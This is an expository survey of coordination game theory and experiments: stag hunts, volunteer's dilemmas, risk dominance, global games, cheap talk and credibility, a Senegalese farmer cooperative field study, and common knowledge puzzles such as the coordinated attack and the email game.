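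Workers who thought another volunteer more likely were also more likely to volunteer themselves, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. A worker who is sure that someone else will volunteer should not do so, since the bonus will come anyway. The conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment behaved similarly, but here a second volunteer adds nothing to the bonus. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to seem lazy or selfish, even to themselves, when they think others are doing their part. But they did not vary the beliefs experimentally, so workers who had decided to volunteer may have assumed that others would do the same.

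The purpose of the work seems to matter too. In a further experiment with 338 people, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some participants that nobody would use the additional ratings. Of these participants, 72% volunteered in teams of 3 but only 55% in teams of 30. When the ratings would be useful, 73% volunteered in teams of 3 and 64% in teams of 30, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of that size. Team size may still have had a smaller effect in that case.

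Together, these studies give mixed support to the claim that individuals hold back more in larger groups, and none to the claim that larger groups are more likely to have nobody act. Even the 55% who volunteered for useless work in teams of 30 were far more than enough. The problem in large teams was waste, with about 160 people in a team of 300 offering to do a job that needed one. The workers could not see whether somebody had already volunteered, though in an ordinary workplace they often could.

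### When one person can spoil the result

Unpredictable behavior helps a large group in the volunteer's dilemma because only one person has to volunteer, but it makes a stag hunt likely to fail because every hunter has to join. When each of 100 people volunteers with a probability of only 5%, someone almost certainly does, whereas 100 hunters who each join with a probability of 95% have a 0.6% chance of all joining.

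In a stag hunt with four players, each receives 10 if all four join. A player who stays out receives 3 whatever the others do, and a player who joins receives 0 if anyone stays out. As in the token version, the only reason not to join is doubt that the others will join.

Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will join with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that all three join is *p*³, so joining is worth 10*p*³ on average. This is more than 3 only if *p*³ is above 0.3, so *p* must be above 0.67. Someone who thinks each of the others is 60% likely to join will rationally stay out, and if all four think so, nobody will join and their pessimism will prove correct.

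With *n* players and the same payoffs, the condition is *p*^(*n* − 1) > 0.3. The required confidence in each of the others rises quickly:

| Number of players | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the others must join with a probability above | 30% | 55% | 67% | 87% | 99% |

This depends heavily on the assumption that the others decide independently. A player needs a 30% chance that *all* of them join, whatever the group size. If the others are sure to act alike, say because they all follow the same leader, 30% confidence in the leader is enough even in a group of 100. Anything that ties people's choices together can therefore help a large group a lot, even if it does little to make any one member more reliable.

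Allowing one person to stay out changes little. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, study a good that a group produces as long as no more than a fixed number of members shirk. Unlike in the stag hunt, shirkers also enjoy the good. Suppose that one member may shirk and that doing one's part costs a fifth of the benefit. In a group of 4, cooperation can take hold if members start out cooperating with a probability above 31%. That probability must be above 73% in a group of 10 and above 97% in a group of 100. If it starts lower, members do better by shirking, and cooperation dies out. But a large group that starts high enough settles at a higher rate of cooperation than a small one.

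### Which equilibrium is safer

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, question an argument that rational players in a stag hunt would choose the equilibrium that is better for all of them. The argument, which follows Schelling, is that the players know they would talk each other into joining if they could talk, so they can reach the same conclusion in silence. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the group is rational as a group, when the question is what each individual should do. They ask the reader to imagine a bet that wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both do best if both accept, but many people would hesitate, and van Damme and Carlsson think they would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

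The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare the risks. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. With two players and the payoffs above, joining is then worth 5 on average and staying out is worth 3, so joining is risk-dominant. If staying out were worth 6, it would be risk-dominant, although both players would still prefer the outcome in which both join. In the bet, accepting loses $40,000 on average at the same odds, so declining is risk-dominant.

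Risk dominance can also be defined by what a player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium. A player loses 7 by staying out when the other joins, and 3 by joining when the other stays out. The product of the two players' losses is 49 for the equilibrium where both join and 9 for the one where both stay out. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, which here is the one where both join.

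With more than two players, different ways of extending this idea give different answers. Werner Güth's rule still compares the products of the losses, so it favours joining however many people have to join. Harsanyi and Selten imagine an outside observer who knows that each player expects the others either all to join or all to stay out, but not how likely the player thinks each outcome is. A player joins if they think the chance that the others all join is greater than 30%, which is true for 70% of the possible beliefs, so the observer expects each player to join with a probability of 0.7. Joining is worth 10 × 0.7³ = 3.43 against three such players, slightly more than the safe 3, but only 2.40 against four. Joining is therefore risk-dominant in a group of four but not in a group of five.

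Harsanyi and Selten's full theory gives priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone over one that is risk dominant, though van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew this was hard to justify.

### How slight uncertainty can rule out joint effort

These rules assume a particular kind of doubt about the other players. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) derive this doubt from the more basic fact that people rarely know the exact payoffs. In what they call a global game, chance determines the payoffs, and each player sees them with a small error.

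Take the two-player stag hunt again, in which joining pays 10 if both join and 0 otherwise. Now let the payoff from staying out be any number from −2 to 12, all equally likely. Each player privately receives an estimate of it that is wrong by at most 0.1. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A player whose estimate is above 10 stays out, since even a successful joint effort would pay less.
2. A player whose estimate is 9.99 knows that the other's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower. There is thus nearly a 50% chance that it is above 10 and that the other player stays out. Joining is worth not much more than 5, so this player stays out as well.
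3. The same reasoning covers everyone with an estimate above 9.9. But then a player just below 9.9 must expect the other to stay out about half the time, and so stays out too. The range of estimates at which players stay out keeps growing downwards.
4. The argument stops at 5. A player with that estimate who expects the other to join half the time finds joining and staying out equally good.

The same reasoning applies from the low end. A player whose estimate is below 0 joins whatever the other does. A player whose estimate is just above 0 therefore expects the other to join at least half the time, so joining is worth about 5 or more, and this player joins too. The range of estimates at which players join extends upwards until it also reaches 5.

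The only remaining strategy is to join if a player's estimate is below 5 and stay out if it is above 5. Suppose staying out pays 6. Both players can tell that it pays about 6 and that joint effort would pay 10, yet the only equilibrium is for both to stay out. If the payoff of 6 were publicly announced to both players, joining would be an equilibrium again. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions, this process always leads to the risk-dominant choice as the errors become very small.

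Their stag hunt paper extends the argument to more players, and the result is less favourable to joint effort than Harsanyi and Selten's rule. Suppose four players each join if their estimate of what staying out pays is below some cutoff, and consider a player whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. As De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026) explain in *Group size as selection device*, the player cannot infer from the estimate how it ranks among the four, so it is equally likely to be the highest, second highest, third or lowest. The other three all join only if it is the highest, which has a probability of 1/4, so joining is worth 2.5 on average. Players therefore join only if staying out seems to pay less than 2.5. In the example it pays 3, so four players with slightly noisy information all stay out, although three would have joined. With *n* players the cutoff is 10/*n*, so ten players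 join only if staying out seems to pay less than 1.

The difficulty comes more from needing everyone to take part than from the number of people. De Sinopoli and colleagues study people deciding whether to join something like an online platform for language practice, which is worthwhile if enough others join. Nobody knows exactly how many potential members there are, and a few enthusiasts will join whatever others do. Here a little private uncertainty also leaves only one equilibrium, but a larger expected group makes people more willing to join. If the expected group is large enough, all the undecided people join.

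People probably don't reason this way. With errors of 0.1, getting from 10 down to 5 takes dozens of steps, and each player has to trust the other to follow them all. The argument also works only if the extreme cases are possible. If both players were certain that staying out was worth between 1 and 9, neither action would be dominant at any estimate, and the chain of reasoning could not start. The argument does show that a good equilibrium can be fragile even when everyone is rational and almost perfectly informed.

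### Minimum-effort experiments

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) provides the best-known evidence on how people behave in this situation. Each player in its game chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because going higher alone wastes effort and going lower alone reduces the minimum.

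In seven groups of 14 to 16 students, players started out fairly optimistic. In the first of ten rounds, 31% chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. But each player's earnings depended on the lowest choice in the group, and no group's minimum in that round was above 4. Players who had chosen more than the minimum then reduced their effort. Within a few rounds the minimum was 1 in every group and stayed there. By the tenth round, 72% of players chose 1.

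Pairs who played together repeatedly did much better, and most of them reached 7. The payoffs were the same, but each player needed less confidence in the other to choose 7. For someone choosing between 7 and 1, the higher effort is worth it if there is more than a 50% chance that nobody else chooses 1. With one partner, that requires more than 50% confidence in that person. In a group of 15, it requires more than 95% confidence in each of the other 14, if they choose independently.

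Confusion or a lack of interest in the money is unlikely to explain the collapse. When van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, so that a player lost nothing by choosing a higher effort than the others, most people chose 7. Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the players were uncertain only about one another's choices.

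The results fit some of the theories better than others. If 7 and 1 are the only choices, the two equilibria are equally risky for a pair. Under Güth's rule they are also equally risky for a group of 15, so the rule can't explain why large groups failed. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance and the global-games argument both correctly predict an effort of 1 in the large groups. But none of these rules explains why people started with high effort and then lowered it. Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991) treats the players as adapting to what they see from round to round instead of working out the right equilibrium in advance, which seems closer to what happened.

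Repetition also gave the pairs an advantage largely unrelated to the risk in a single round. A player who chose 7 while the partner chose 1 lost 60 cents compared with playing safe, but the partner could see the result and respond in the next round. In the large groups, players learned only the lowest choice after each round. One person choosing 7 did not change that number, so the others could not tell that anyone had chosen it.

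## When a statement of intent can be believed

The players in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment could not tell each other their plans. If one had been able to announce "I will choose 7" before a round, the others would have had to decide whether to believe it.

Listeners can rationally ignore a statement of intent. If they ignore the speaker, the speaker may as well talk at random, which gives them good reason to keep ignoring what they hear. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Letting people talk before a stag hunt therefore never removes the bad equilibrium. The theory also doesn't guarantee that words keep their usual meaning, since "yes" could mean no if everybody understood it that way.

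Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, consider it absurd to treat messages as meaningless ("babbling") when people share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. In their example, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together in a town with three good restaurants, and Susan says she is going to the second. If Roberto treated this as noise, he would probably eat alone. In their account, a listener starts from the literal meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want him to believe them.

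### Two tests of credibility

A statement of intent is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. Susan's statement is self-committing because, if she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects him to go to the second restaurant and so wants to go there too.

A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. Susan's statement also passes this test, because if she were really going to the third restaurant, she would not want to send Roberto to the second. (This test also applies to statements about facts, such as how much it would cost the speaker to help. The first test applies only to plans.)

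A statement that passes both tests solves the problem completely. Susan and Roberto each get a payoff of 3 from meeting at a good restaurant. If they couldn't talk, they might both go to the station, the obvious place to meet, as in Schelling's experiments, and get only 1 each.

Promises to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fail both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Susan and Roberto work on a joint project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack off. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. If Susan says she will work hard, she still does better by slacking off whether or not Roberto believes her, and she wants him to believe her whatever she plans to do. Even if he believes her, he also does better by slacking off. The promise "I will give all ten" fails in the same way in the four-player public goods dilemma. People often cooperate after talking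 freely about such a dilemma, but something other than the game's payoffs must explain why.

The stag hunt is harder to judge. Farrell and Rabin take their example from the game theorist Robert Aumann and call the hunters Artemis and Calliope. Artemis's payoff comes first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

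Artemis's statement "I will hunt stag" is self-committing. If she thinks Calliope believes it, she expects Calliope to hunt stag, and she gets 9 by joining her instead of 8 by hunting rabbits. But the statement is not self-signalling. If Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis then has the rabbits to herself and gets 8 instead of 7.

### Aumann's argument and Farrell's reply

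Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talk should make no difference in this game. The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever Artemis plans to do, she is better off if Calliope hunts stag. She gets 9 instead of 0 if she hunts stag herself, and 8 instead of 7 if she hunts rabbits.
2. So if saying "I will hunt stag" makes Calliope at all more likely to hunt stag, Artemis gains by saying it, whatever her plan.
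3. Calliope therefore expects to hear the same words from an Artemis who plans to hunt stag and from one who plans to hunt rabbits. The words tell her nothing about which of the two she is dealing with.
4. Calliope is then exactly as confident as she was before. If *p* is the chance that Artemis hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 9*p* to Calliope and hunting rabbits is worth 7 + *p*. Stag is better only if *p* is above 7/8. If she was 60% confident before the conversation, she is still 60% confident and hunts rabbits.

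The same holds if both hunters promise to hunt stag, so Aumann concluded that an agreement to play the better equilibrium conveys no information about what they will do. Harsanyi wrote in 1995 that this argument had helped convince him to choose between equilibria by risk dominance alone, which his earlier theory with Selten had not done.

Aumann's argument applies when people who play safe still benefit if others take the risk. In the four-player stag hunt with tokens, a player who keeps the tokens ends with 10 whatever the others do, and so gains nothing by persuading the others to give. The first step of the argument therefore fails in this game.

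Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument is strong but suspect that talk would still help the two hunters considerably in coordinating on the stag. They compare the hunters to two firms considering collusion. Each firm would like the other to cut its output whether or not it means to cut its own, so an invitation to collude is not self-signalling either. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law.

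Farrell had already given a more precise reply in a 1988 article. The third step of the argument assumes that Artemis has a plan when she speaks, and Farrell agreed that the argument is compelling if she does. But suppose she speaks first and decides afterwards. If she says "rabbits" and Calliope believes her, both hunt rabbits and Artemis gets 7. If she says "stag" and Calliope believes her, Artemis's best choice is to hunt stag, and she gets 9. She has no plan to hide, so she would most want to say "stag" and, if believed, would want to do it. Calliope can work this out too, which gives her a reason to believe Artemis.

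*Believing when Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2015) formalizes this reply by assuming that a listener believes a speaker whenever the speaker could be telling the truth in equilibrium. If the speaker talks before choosing, both "stag" and "rabbits" are believable, so the speaker says "stag" and both hunt stag. If the speaker has already chosen in secret, one who chose rabbits would also say "stag", so the listener learns nothing. *Timing of messages and the Aumann conjecture* (Zultan, 2013) reaches a similar result by treating the speaker as two separate selves, one that talks and one that acts. In that model, messages can be informative in equilibrium only if the speaker talks before choosing.

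These models show that belief can be rational, but not that people will believe each other. Schlag and Vida rule out babbling by assumption. Farrell's reply also depends on Artemis being confident that Calliope believes her, since Artemis too should hunt stag only if she is more than 7/8 sure that Calliope will. Aumann and Farrell therefore each describe something that could happen, and experiments are needed to find out which of them is right about real people.

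### Messages in Barcelona and Manchester

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran such a test in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, participants played a stag hunt with a randomly chosen partner. One member of each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper, and the other read it before both chose. Each player earned 90 pesetas if both hunted stag and 70 if both played safe. If only one hunted stag, the player who played safe earned 80 and the other earned 50, 10 or nothing, depending on the version. For the risk of hunting stag to be worth taking, a player had to be at least 67% confident that the other would do the same when the lone hunter earned 50, and at least 88% confident when the lone hunter earned nothing.

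With a message, 86% of pairs reached the efficient outcome, compared with 13% to 21% without one, depending on the version. Of the speakers, 95% said they would choose the stag, and those who did kept their word 94% of the time. That rate is above the required confidence in all three versions, so their listeners were right to believe them.

To check whether the participants had simply felt bound by what they had written, Charness had other participants send the same kind of message before a prisoner's dilemma. Of 90 speakers, 71 announced that they would cooperate, but only 7 of those 71 did. Both players cooperated in 2 of the 90 pairs. People were willing to break a written promise when doing so earned them more, and their partners expected them to.

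Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. In this treatment, the speaker filled in the decision form before writing the message, and the listener knew this. In the version where a lone stag hunter earned 10, the share of pairs that both hunted stag was:

| No message | Action first, then message | Message first, then action |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 38% | 88% |

The payoffs are the same in all three columns, and the speaker has the same incentive to mislead in the last two. Whether the speaker wrote the message before or after deciding still made a large difference, as Farrell's reply suggests. But the middle figure averages very different results from six groups of six people, each playing among themselves. Two groups hunted stag almost every time, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two remained mixed. A cautious statistical test that counts each group as one observation cannot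 distinguish these results from those without messages.

Talk worked less well in other experiments. In a study by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), whose results Charness reports, the safe action earned 800 points whatever the other player did, and hunting stag earned 1,000 if both did it and nothing otherwise. In the second half of the experiment, no pairs hunted stag together without messages, 53% did when one player sent a message, and 90% did when both sent one at the same time. A player who planned to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading the other, so these results don't test Aumann's argument.

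*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compares Cooper and colleagues' payoffs with a version in which playing safe earns 900 if the other player hunts stag and 700 if not. In this version, as in Aumann's example, hunting stag is the better choice only if a player is more than 7/8 confident that the other will hunt stag too. The experiment had 160 participants in Manchester. In the games with messages, both players sent them by computer. Without messages, people behaved almost the same in the two versions. With messages, players in Aumann's version said they would hunt stag 81% of the time but did so only 42% of the time.

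The two games differed most in how often people kept their agreements. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, both players announced the stag 148 times and both then hunted it 137 times (93%). In Aumann's version, players made the same agreement 130 times, but both kept it only 32 times (25%). After such an agreement, each player hunted the stag about half the time, well below the 7/8 needed to make joining worthwhile. A player in Manchester who wanted to earn as much as possible should have announced the stag and then played safe.

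A third game in Manchester shows that honest talk does not always lead players to the better outcome. Clark and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a player who played safe wanted the other to play safe too, which removed any reason to lie. Players mostly kept their agreements, but only about half the announcements were for the efficient action, and most play settled on the worse equilibrium, which was worth 900 points instead of 1,000. Clark and colleagues suspect that the extra 100 points were too few to persuade people to take the risk.

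### Why the results differ

The share of pairs that reached the efficient outcome in the main experiments was:

| Payoffs and place | No messages | One speaker | Two speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action always pays the same (Cooper and colleagues) | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Same payoffs, Manchester | 2% | – | 70% |
| Same payoffs, Barcelona | – | 72% | – |
| Aumann's type of payoffs, Manchester | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
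| Same payoffs as in the row above, Barcelona | – | 84% | – |
| Three other versions of Aumann's game, Barcelona | 16% | 86% | – |

In Manchester, the incentive to mislead was the only difference between the two games, and it cut the success rate from 70% to 18.5%. But when Charness used the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona with one speaker per pair, every speaker announced the stag and 84% of pairs reached the efficient outcome. So the payoffs alone can't explain why talk failed in Manchester.

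Charness suggests three other explanations. Two messages sent at the same time may be harder to interpret than one, people may take a written message more seriously than one on a computer, and students in one city may expect more honesty than students in another. The two experiments differed in all three ways, so their results can't show which difference mattered.

Most of the failure in Manchester came from people who did not trust an agreement they had just made. Conflicting announcements explain only a small part of it. In Aumann's version, both players announced the stag in 65% of pairs, so if they had all kept their word, the success rate would have been at least 65% instead of 18.5%.

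This distrust was correct, and so was the trust in Barcelona. Speakers do best to keep their word if they think listeners believe them, but if listeners expect them to break it, they do best to play safe, and their word is worth little. Participants in both cities played ten rounds, so they learned from experience how others behaved. A group may therefore settle into either pattern, and a small difference in initial expectations could decide which one. Aumann and Farrell would then each be right about some groups.

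Messages also influence people when, in theory, they shouldn't. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström let one player send a message before each of eight different one-shot games. Speakers used messages both to coordinate and to deceive. The messages changed listeners' beliefs and behaviour even in games where ruling out dominated actions leaves only one reasonable outcome.

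### When two people want different outcomes

Letting both players speak, rather than just one, seems to help when they want the same outcome and mainly need reassurance. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, a lone speaker still had to guess whether the listener was convinced, but when both spoke, each heard the other's stated intent.

A second speaker can do harm when the players disagree about which equilibrium they want. Farrell and Rabin discuss the battle of the sexes, a game in which Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers a boxing match. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise, both get nothing.

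If only Pat can speak, Pat says "I'm going to the opera." The statement passes both tests, so Chris goes too. But if they speak at the same time, Pat names the opera and Chris names the boxing match. Each statement would be credible alone, but after hearing both, neither player knows where the other will go. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

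Talking may remove only part of the loss from such a conflict. Suppose they can't talk, and each chooses with the probabilities that leave the other indifferent, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Each then goes to their own favourite event two thirds of the time, so they meet 44% of the time and get 0.67 each on average. Now let them announce their plans once, at the same moment. If they name the same event, they go there, and otherwise they choose as if they had never talked. In the symmetric equilibrium, each names their own favourite 80% of the time, they meet 62% of the time, and they get 0.93 each on average. This is still less than the 1 that either of them would get by giving in at the start.

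Further rounds of talk help very little in this model. People hold out more firmly when they know they can talk again, and Pat and Chris meet at most two thirds of the time, however many rounds there are. Matthew Rabin proved a more general result in 1994: with enough rounds, in any plausible equilibrium, each player can expect at least what they would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, because a player can always say "You choose." For Pat and Chris, that minimum is only 1 each, out of a total of 3 they could have shared.

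The evidence supports these doubts about two speakers. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1989 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which two-way messages were much less effective than one-way messages in a similar game. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2010) found the same pattern in theory for players who think only a few steps ahead. In simple symmetric games, a message from one player never makes coordination on an equilibrium less likely. Messages from both players raise payoffs further in some of these games but lower them in others.

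The volunteer's dilemma involves the same kind of conflict. In the token version, "I will give" passes both tests. If the others believe it, they keep their tokens, so the speaker does best to give. A player who planned to keep would not say it, because the others would then keep theirs too. One offer solves the group's problem, but everyone would rather say "not me" and wait for someone else to offer. If all four speak at once, they may learn only that nobody wants to give.

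### Announcements in larger groups

In a group, each listener has to believe several people at once. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested this with van Huyck and colleagues' minimum-effort game. Groups of nine played eight rounds. In some groups, every player sent a message from 1 to 7 before each round and then saw how many people had sent each number.

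By the end, most players in the four groups without messages had stopped choosing 7, while most players in six of the eight groups with messages still chose it. In one of those six groups, all nine players chose 7 in every round and earned the maximum of $10.40 each. But messages did not always help. One of the other two groups with messages fell to the worst equilibrium, and in one group with messages the average player earned $3.90, less than in any group without them.

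The messages seem to have worked mainly by keeping players optimistic after the first round. They did not raise first-round choices, since about 80% of players chose 7 with or without them. Without messages, a single low choice was usually enough to start a collapse. Blume and Ortmann note that a player in this game never loses if the others raise their effort, so the messages are not self-signalling. Most players still told the truth, and 86% of those who announced 7 in the first round chose it. In the two groups that failed, many more players announced 7 and then chose a lower number.

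A field experiment in Senegal tested messages in still larger groups, and with more at stake. Groundnut farmers there can sell their crop through a cooperative or directly to local traders, who pay cash on delivery. The cooperative can get a better price only if enough members sell through it. In an earlier survey of 27 cooperatives whose main stated purpose was to sell together, nearly all the farmers thought this would help them. But only 11 of the cooperatives had sold anything together in 2011, and only half the members of those 11 had taken part. Two thirds of the farmers expected other members to sell to traders instead.

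In *Cheap Talk and Coordination in the Lab and in the Field*, Aflagah, Bernard and Viceisza (2019) tested whether farmers would sell together if they knew one another's plans. They began with a game in which farmers from the same cooperative played in groups of 10 or 20, each with six chips. Each chip a farmer kept was worth 2,000 CFA francs (about $5). In the basic version, each chip sent to the group was worth 3,000 francs if the group sent enough chips in total and 500 otherwise, so sending chips made sense for a farmer who was more than 60% confident that the group would succeed. In some sessions, the farmers first told the experimenter in private how many chips they planned to send, and the experimenter wrote all the plans on a board without names. This raised the share of farmers who sent any chips by 11 percentage points in groups of 20, but had no clear effect in groups of 10.

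Six months later, the researchers ran a similar test with real harvests in 79 cooperatives. They asked members how much they planned to sell through the cooperative. Shortly before the selling season, they revealed these plans at public meetings in a randomly chosen subset of the cooperatives. Farmers who learned the others' plans sold more through the cooperative. The effect was again concentrated in larger groups. The effect on the chance that a farmer sold anything through the cooperative grew by about one percentage point with each additional member. The cooperatives' own records gave similar results, so the farmers were probably not just overstating their sales to please the researchers.

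Aumann's argument does not apply to these farmers. Someone who plans to sell to a trader gets the trader's price whatever the others do, and so has no reason to mislead them. The farmers lacked confidence in each other, and there was more doubt to remove in larger groups. The evidence on group size is not conclusive. The researchers could not assign cooperatives to different sizes, and larger ones may differ in other ways. They could set group size in the game, but the effect on the number of chips sent was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. Aflagah and colleagues also cite a laboratory study by Feltovich and Grossman (2015) in which talk helped less as groups grew from 2 to 15 people. In that study, one player told everybody what to do, and the players did not learn one another's plans.

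Some cooperatives heard only the total amount that members planned to sell together, while others also heard how many members planned to sell each amount. Sales rose more than twice as much when farmers heard the full breakdown. A large total might come from one big producer, who could change his mind and sell alone. The breakdown let farmers see whether many members planned to take part.

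## Why everyone must know that everyone has heard

The Senegalese farmers heard one another's plans at public meetings, so each farmer also knew that the others had heard them. If the researchers had instead phoned each farmer separately with the same figures, a farmer who believed them might still have wondered whether anyone else had received a call, and so whether the others had any new reason to sell together.

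The muddy children puzzle shows that a public statement can matter even when it tells nobody anything new. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was the muddy one. Bob reasons the same way about her.

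Both children could already see that at least one of them was muddy. But Alice did not know that Bob knew it, because for all she knew her own forehead was clean. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the puzzle to introduce levels of group knowledge. At the first level, everyone knows a fact, and at the second, everyone also knows that everyone knows it. A fact is common knowledge if this continues without end. The father's announcement made the mud common knowledge at once, because each child saw the other hear it. If he had secretly told each child the same thing, it would not have helped them.

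### Two generals and a messenger

People who can't gather in one place have to build these levels by sending messages. In the coordinated attack problem, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

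General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it has arrived, so B sends a confirmation. That arrives too, but B doesn't know that A has received it. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to make a joint attack safe. Suppose that five delivered messages were enough, but four were not. The general who sends the fifth attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general may attack alone, the other must attack even if the fifth message did not arrive, so four would have been enough. The same argument applies to the fourth message, and so on down to none, when the generals would have to attack even though B has not heard of the plan.

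This proof assumes that the generals accept no risk of a lone attack. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show that the problem nearly disappears if the generals accept a small risk and reliably follow orders. A can attack after sending one message and B after receiving it. If 99% of messages arrive, 99% of these attacks will be joint. The problem returns when each general decides independently whether to take the risk.

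### The email game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) studies a version in which the players make their own decisions. In an example with the same structure, Nora and Sam can do a job together, but it is worth doing only on good days. Four days in five are good, and only Nora can tell which. On a good day, each earns 10 if both act. Anyone who acts alone or on a bad day loses 20, and anyone who stays out gets 0. Acting is therefore worthwhile only for a player who is more than two thirds sure that the day is good and the other will act.

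On good days, Nora's computer automatically emails Sam's. His computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost, which happens to one in ten. Each player sees how many emails have arrived, then decides.

1. On a bad day, Nora stays out.
2. Suppose Sam has received nothing. Either the day is bad (20%), or it is good and the first email got lost (80% × 10% = 8%). The chance that it is bad is 20/28, or 71%, so Sam stays out.
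3. Suppose Nora knows the day is good but has received no confirmation. Either her email got lost (10%), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (90% × 10% = 9%). The chance that Sam has received nothing, and so stays out, is 10/19, or 53%. Nora can be at most 47% confident that he will act, so she stays out too.
4. Suppose Sam has received one email. He knows the day is good, but has no reply to his confirmation. It is again 53% likely that his own last email got lost. If it did, Nora has no confirmation and stays out, so Sam does too.
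5. The same calculation applies to Nora with one confirmation, to Sam with two emails, and so on without end.

The players never act, however many emails arrive. At least ten get through on more than a third of good days. A better connection doesn't help. If only one email in a hundred got lost, the 53% chance that the other player stays out would fall to just over 50%, but a player will act only if that chance is at most 33%. If both could see what kind of day it was, they could earn 8 each on average instead of nothing. The reasoning resembles that of global games, where doubt also spreads step by step from an extreme case.

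### Which assumptions cause the failure

In real life, people would usually go ahead after a few confirmations. Lederman (*Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, 2017) argues that this would be rational and that the models are wrong to predict otherwise. He rejects their assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. After ten emails, the argument for staying out works only if Nora is sure what Sam believes about what she believes, and so on through many layers. If Sam has received two emails and thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that someone in Nora's position would just go ahead, he should go ahead too, even if he understands the argument perfectly.

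Morris and Shin keep the assumption of rationality but change the messages, because Nora and Sam would do better with fewer emails. Suppose her computer sends one email and his never replies. Nora expects no confirmation, so she learns nothing from silence and remains 90% sure that Sam has her email. In one equilibrium, she acts on every good day and he acts whenever the email arrives. They succeed on 90% of good days, and the same equilibrium would exist at any loss rate below a third.

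So it isn't the loss of messages by itself that causes the failure. It is the endless exchange of confirmations, in which each player always thinks it slightly more likely than not that their own last email got lost. Even then, according to Morris and Shin, two other conditions are necessary:

- **The players can't commit themselves in advance.** Before the day starts, both would gain by binding themselves to act as in the one-email version. But when no confirmation comes, Nora would rather stay out.
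- **The loss from acting alone falls only on the person who acts.** If it cost both of them 20, Nora would need only 40% confidence in Sam to act, because staying out would no longer protect her.

The result also depends on how risky the joint action is. If it were worth trying at 30% confidence, as in the two-player stag hunt where staying out had a payoff of 3, Nora's 47% would be enough.

### Almost common knowledge

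*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a probability *p*. Suppose *p* is 90%. A fact is then common *p*-belief in a group if all the members are at least 90% sure of it, all are at least 90% sure that the whole group is this sure, and so on without end.

When Nora's single email has arrived, it is common 90%-belief that the day is good. Sam is certain that the email has arrived, and Nora is 90% sure. The probability doesn't shrink from level to level, because both are at least 90% sure that the email has arrived, and its arrival guarantees that they are both this sure. With endless confirmations, however, they never reach common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more, even after a thousand emails.

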